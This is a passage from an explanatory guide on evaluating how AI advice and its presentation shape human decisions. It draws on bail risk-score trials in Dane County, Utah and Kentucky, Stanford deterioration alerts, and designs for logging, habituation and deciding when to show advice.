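*Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* describes a trial of this kind at UCLA Health in California. The hospital wanted to discourage staff from repeating a blood-sugar test within 30 days. Whenever someone began to order a repeat, the software silently enrolled the patient and showed an alert in a random half of cases, with the other half serving as the comparison.

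The system should still run the AI on cases where it gives officers no advice, and store the result. Otherwise, the bank can't tell whether officers would have agreed with the AI anyway.

#### The Dane County bail trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied how a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) affected these decisions. The PSA rates the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It came with a bail recommendation.

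Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors couldn't influence them, so whether the judge received the score was nearly random. The analysis covered the first hearings of 1,891 people.

A helpful score should make a judge stricter with some people and more lenient with others, so its average effect on bail decisions can't show whether the score helped. Imai and colleagues therefore grouped people by how those people would behave under each decision.

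| Type of case | New crime if released? | New crime if detained? | Effect of a helpful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | Fewer detentions |
| Preventable | Yes | No | More detentions |
| Risky | Yes | Yes | Depends on the cost of detention |

The estimand, meaning the quantity the researchers wanted to estimate, was the effect of the score on each type:

effect = P(detain with score, given the type) − P(detain without score, given the type)

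Nobody can observe a person's type, because it includes what they would have done under the other decision. The researchers assumed that the score affected people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, and that detention never made anyone more likely to offend. With randomisation, these assumptions are enough to find the direction of each effect. For example, if fewer people commit crimes when the judge sees the score, the judge must have detained more of the preventable cases.

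To estimate the size of the effects, the researchers also had to assume that their data included everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. That assumption is doubtful, because lawyers sometimes told the judge about jobs and family ties that were not in the data. The researchers tested how much such gaps could matter and found broadly similar results, though the results for women became very uncertain.

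The score had little overall effect. The judge gave signature bonds in 74.8% of cases without it and 74.4% with it. The score may have made the judge more lenient with women, whatever their risk, and stricter with riskier men, which would widen an existing gender gap. The evidence about gender is weak because only 400 of the 1,891 people were women and only 109 people committed a new violent crime. The score had no clear effect on racial differences.

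#### What the average concealed

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge's decisions in the same trial with the PSA's recommendations. By its counts, the judge's decisions matched the recommendations more often when the judge had seen them.

| The judge followed a recommendation for | Without seeing it | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
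| A signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |

The judge's overall agreement with the PSA's recommendations rose by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The judge became more lenient where the PSA recommended leniency and stricter where it recommended cash bail. These changes cancelled out in the overall rate of cash bail, so an auditor who compared only that rate would have concluded that the score had no influence.

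The selective labels problem makes it harder to tell whether the decisions improved. If the judge gives someone a signature bond and they commit a crime, the court's records show the error. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns whether the person would have behaved well on a signature bond.

Randomisation avoids this problem because both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. If a larger share of one group is observed to get signature bonds and commit no crime, a smaller share of that group must be getting cash bail unnecessarily.

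| Share of all cases | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |

Visible errors fell by about 1.1 points, and unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by about 0.7. The total drop was a little under 2 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement. They also found that following the PSA's recommendation in every case would tend to produce more errors, particularly unnecessary cash bail, than leaving the decision to the judge.

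### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

An organisation that can't randomise may be able to use a score cutoff instead, because many systems add an alert or a label when a score reaches one. If the cutoff is 65, a patient who scores 64.9 and one who scores 65.1 are nearly identical, but staff get an alert only about the second. In a regression discontinuity analysis, researchers fit one line to the results below the cutoff and another to those above it. The gap between the two lines at the cutoff estimates the effect of the alert.

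The method assumes that nothing else that affects the result jumps at the cutoff. It fails if staff can alter a score to get it past the cutoff, or if the cutoff also triggers some other change.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used this method at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's risk score reached 65, the system alerted the nurse and physician and prompted them to meet and work through a checklist. For patients at the cutoff, the researchers estimated that the intervention reduced the combined rate of emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac or respiratory arrests by 10.4 percentage points.

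The researchers tested the assumption. Scores did not bunch on one side of 65, and patients' age and other illnesses did not jump there. They also found no significant jump in emergencies among patients whose scores staff never saw. This check is especially useful because a jump without an alert would have suggested another cause.

The result is still uncertain. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 20.1-point reduction to a 0.8-point reduction, and it included zero when the researchers used patients more than nine points from the cutoff. The estimate also combines the effects of the alert, the meeting and the checklist, and it applies only to patients near 65.

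#### When the cutoff changes several things

Kentucky judges already had risk predictions for defendants when a new policy in June 2011 added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk cases. High-risk cases had no such recommendation. Comparing cases on either side of the line between moderate and high risk would not isolate the recommendation's effect, because other relevant factors also changed at that line.

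Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, dealt with this by comparing the jump at the line before the policy with the jump after it. Suppose decisions without money bail were 10 percentage points more common just below the line before June 2011, and 25 points more common afterwards. The difference of 15 points is the policy's effect, provided that nothing else changed the jump at that time.

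The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the rest, Albright found that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff.

This shows that turning a prediction into advice can have a large effect even when the prediction stays the same. The advice may have changed judges' incentives rather than caused errors of judgement. Albright suggests that a judge who follows an official recommendation can expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime.

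### What the system should record

These methods depend on knowing what the operator saw, so a useful log would contain the following.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The model's full input, version and settings | Replaying the case |
| Its probabilities as well as its answer | Finding shifts too small to change the answer |
| Every option it produced, including those dropped before display | Checking whether filters remove good options |
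| The words and order on the screen | Comparing displays |
| The officer's first view, final choice and the time of each | Finding out when the decision changed |
| How the software chose the display | Separating random variation from habit |
| The AI's advice when the officer did not see it | Measuring how often officers would agree anyway |

It matters why the system displayed each item as it did, because logs can look like experimental data when they aren't. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that users of a platform for short-term work were about 10 percentage points less likely to save the item in position 16 than the one at the top. But the platform had not randomised the ranking, so some or all of that difference may be due to better items being higher on the list.

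In a later trial of the PSA in Utah, judges made the first bail decision from written files, without a hearing. For *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) obtained everything the judges saw, including the police officer's sworn account of the arrest. It is therefore more plausible than in Dane County that the data include whatever influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour.

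The Utah trial covered 9,855 cases. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges agreed in about 20% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 28% after seeing it, according to the published counts. They were still stricter than the PSA in most of these cases, so the agreement rate alone would have hidden how much the recommendation influenced them.

### Asking people and watching them work

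Interviews can reveal workarounds that aren't clear from a log, such as the switching between viewers that radiologists reported in the mammography study. Asking people what they do, such as when they open the AI's advice and how they respond if it seems wrong, is more useful than asking whether the wording influenced them, because people often can't tell.

Process tracing means recording how someone reaches a decision, for example with eye tracking, mouse movements or timing. Suppose officers favour the first of three loans on a list. If eye tracking shows that most never look at the third, a shorter list might help. If they read all three and still favour the first, the problem is in how they compare the loans. But eye tracking can't show how much weight someone gave to what they read, and a quick decision may be careless or easy.

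A system can also ask officers for an intermediate judgement, such as whether they agree with the AI. Asking could change the decision, so the bank should ask in only a random share of cases and use the total-probability check to compare those cases with the rest.

### When earlier cases affect later ones

Randomising case by case assumes that an officer's decision on one file doesn't depend on whether earlier files came with advice. But an officer who has seen the AI's advice fifty times may have started to rely on it or ignore it, and may have forgotten how to decide without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

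Suppose officers make the following errors after a month. The figures are invented.

| Advice on earlier files | Advice on this file | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 20% |
| Never | Yes | 12% |
| Always | Yes | 18% |
| Always | No | 24% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that such figures can separate:

- The immediate effect compares officers who get advice for the first time with those who have never had it. Here it cuts errors by 8 points.
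- The habituation effect compares officers who are used to the advice with those getting it for the first time. It adds 6 points.
- The global effect compares always having advice with never having it. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, a reduction of 2 points.
- The skilling effect compares officers who have just lost the advice with those who never had it. It adds 4 points, which suggests that officers have lost some skill.

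Suppose the bank gives advice on a random half of files, and officers develop half of each habit. They make errors on 15% of files with advice and 22% without it. The trial suggests that the AI cuts errors by 7 points, but giving advice on every file would cut them by only 2. Adding more files to the trial won't fix this, because the files without advice no longer show how officers would perform if they had never used the AI.

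The choice of cutoff can cause a similar problem. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated judges who became less responsive to an algorithm's advice when it recommended detention too often. The measured effect of the advice depended on the cutoff for recommending detention.

The simplest design gives each officer advice either always or never. This estimates the global effect efficiently but can't separate its parts. Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design, which adds officers who start getting advice at different times and others who stop. In week four, for example, comparing officers who have always had advice with those who have just started gives the habituation effect. Comparing those who have just stopped with those who never had advice gives the skilling effect.

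With five time periods, the design has ten schedules, so it needs at least ten officers and preferably many more. Spreading officers over so many schedules makes each comparison less precise. The method assumes that officers don't influence one another and that the model doesn't change during the trial. It is most useful when a pilot study or staff interviews suggest that people's behaviour is changing.

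In the Dane County trial, the judge saw the score in some cases and not in others, so habits could have carried over from one set of cases to the other. Imai and colleagues tested for this and found no evidence of it, but Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai's team acknowledged the test might have been too weak to detect it.

### Using a few measurements to decide when to show advice

Once a bank knows how its officers respond to AI advice, it still has to decide in which cases to show it to them. Testing every possible policy would take too long. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) show in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that one curve can be enough. The curve, V(x), is the probability that a person decides correctly after learning that the AI estimates the chance of "yes" as x.

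The AI's probabilities must be calibrated, so that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. When the AI gives a statement probability x, a person who follows it is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Comparing this with V(x) shows who should decide, as in this invented example.

| AI's probability that a statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the figure is right | Better choice |
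|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 72% | Person |
| 70% | 70% | 76% | Person |
| 95% | 95% | 88% | AI |

The shape of the curve V also shows how much detail to give. Suppose a screen replaced the figures 60% and 80% with a single message meaning "about 70%". If V is convex (curves upwards), people are right more often on average when they see the two separate figures.

The researchers estimated V in an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. They used it to predict how five policies would perform, then tested the policies in a second experiment. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

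The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and left the other cases to people, who were shown the AI's probability. Hiding the probability worked about equally well, so most of the benefit came from choosing who decided, and very little from advising people. When people had to make every decision, showing them the AI's probability was clearly better than showing nothing, and three simple messages worked about as well as exact figures.

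The assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys is the important limitation for finding presentation effects, because it rules out framing effects. The researchers avoided framing effects by presenting every message as a probability, so their success doesn't show that wording is harmless. A bank could test for these effects by estimating the curve separately for each wording. If people were right 76% of the time after reading "70% likely to repay" but 71% after "30% likely to default", the gap would reveal a framing effect, and the bank would need more than one curve.

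### Rare outcomes, missing answers and consent

The most important outcomes are often so rare that detecting a change in them takes a very large trial. In the Dane County trial, 5.8% of people committed a new violent crime. Detecting a fall of one percentage point with 80% power would take roughly 16,000 cases, more than eight times as many as the trial had. Researchers can detect a change in decisions with far fewer cases, but such a change shows only that the display had an influence, not that it did harm.

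Random assignment can reveal that one of two displays with the same content causes bias, even when nobody ever learns the right answer. To find out which display is worse, a bank could ask experts to review a sample of files without seeing the AI's advice, then count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately.

Randomising real decisions also raises an ethical problem, because someone might be refused a loan only because of which screen the software picked. The applicant may never know about the test. In Dane County, the analysis depended on the score affecting arrestees only through the judge's decision, so telling arrestees about the score could have undermined the results. Harvard's review board approved that experiment.

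The usual defence of such experiments is that every applicant already gets a display that someone chose, often without testing it. This is convincing when a bank compares two wordings it would be willing to use for everyone, but much weaker when a hospital withholds an alert that probably prevents emergencies. For the hospital, a threshold comparison or a gradual introduction across wards would be easier to justify. Deliberately wrong advice belongs in exercises with closed cases, where it can't hurt anyone.

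Officers who know they are being tested in an exercise may check the advice more carefully than usual. If a bank finds an effect in an exercise, it can confirm the effect with a small live test that compares two acceptable displays.

### Matching methods to features

A bank can combine staggered start and stop dates with live randomisation or withheld advice to see whether an effect changes with experience. The table shows how each basic method applies to the four presentation features.

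| Method | Option count | Option source | Order | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Give the model more or fewer options | Change the author's label in the model's input | Reverse or shuffle the options | Reword the question |
| Live randomisation | Show one option or several | Show the operator's own list or the AI's | Shuffle the list, or move the advice before or after the operator's view | Show equivalent wordings |
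| Withheld advice | Compare the AI's list with unaided decisions | Look for options that only the operator or only the AI produces | Compare decisions made before and after advice | Poor fit, because it removes the whole message |
| Threshold comparison | Works if the cutoff changes how many options appear | Works if the cutoff changes who drafts them | Works if the cutoff changes when advice appears | Works if the cutoff changes only the wording |
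| Logs alone | Find options dropped before display | Trace who produced each option | Find links between position and choice, but not their cause | Find links between wording and choice, but not their cause |
| Interviews, gaze and timing | See whether people read the whole list | Ask how people use the AI's suggestions | See what people read first | Weak, because people may not notice the effect |
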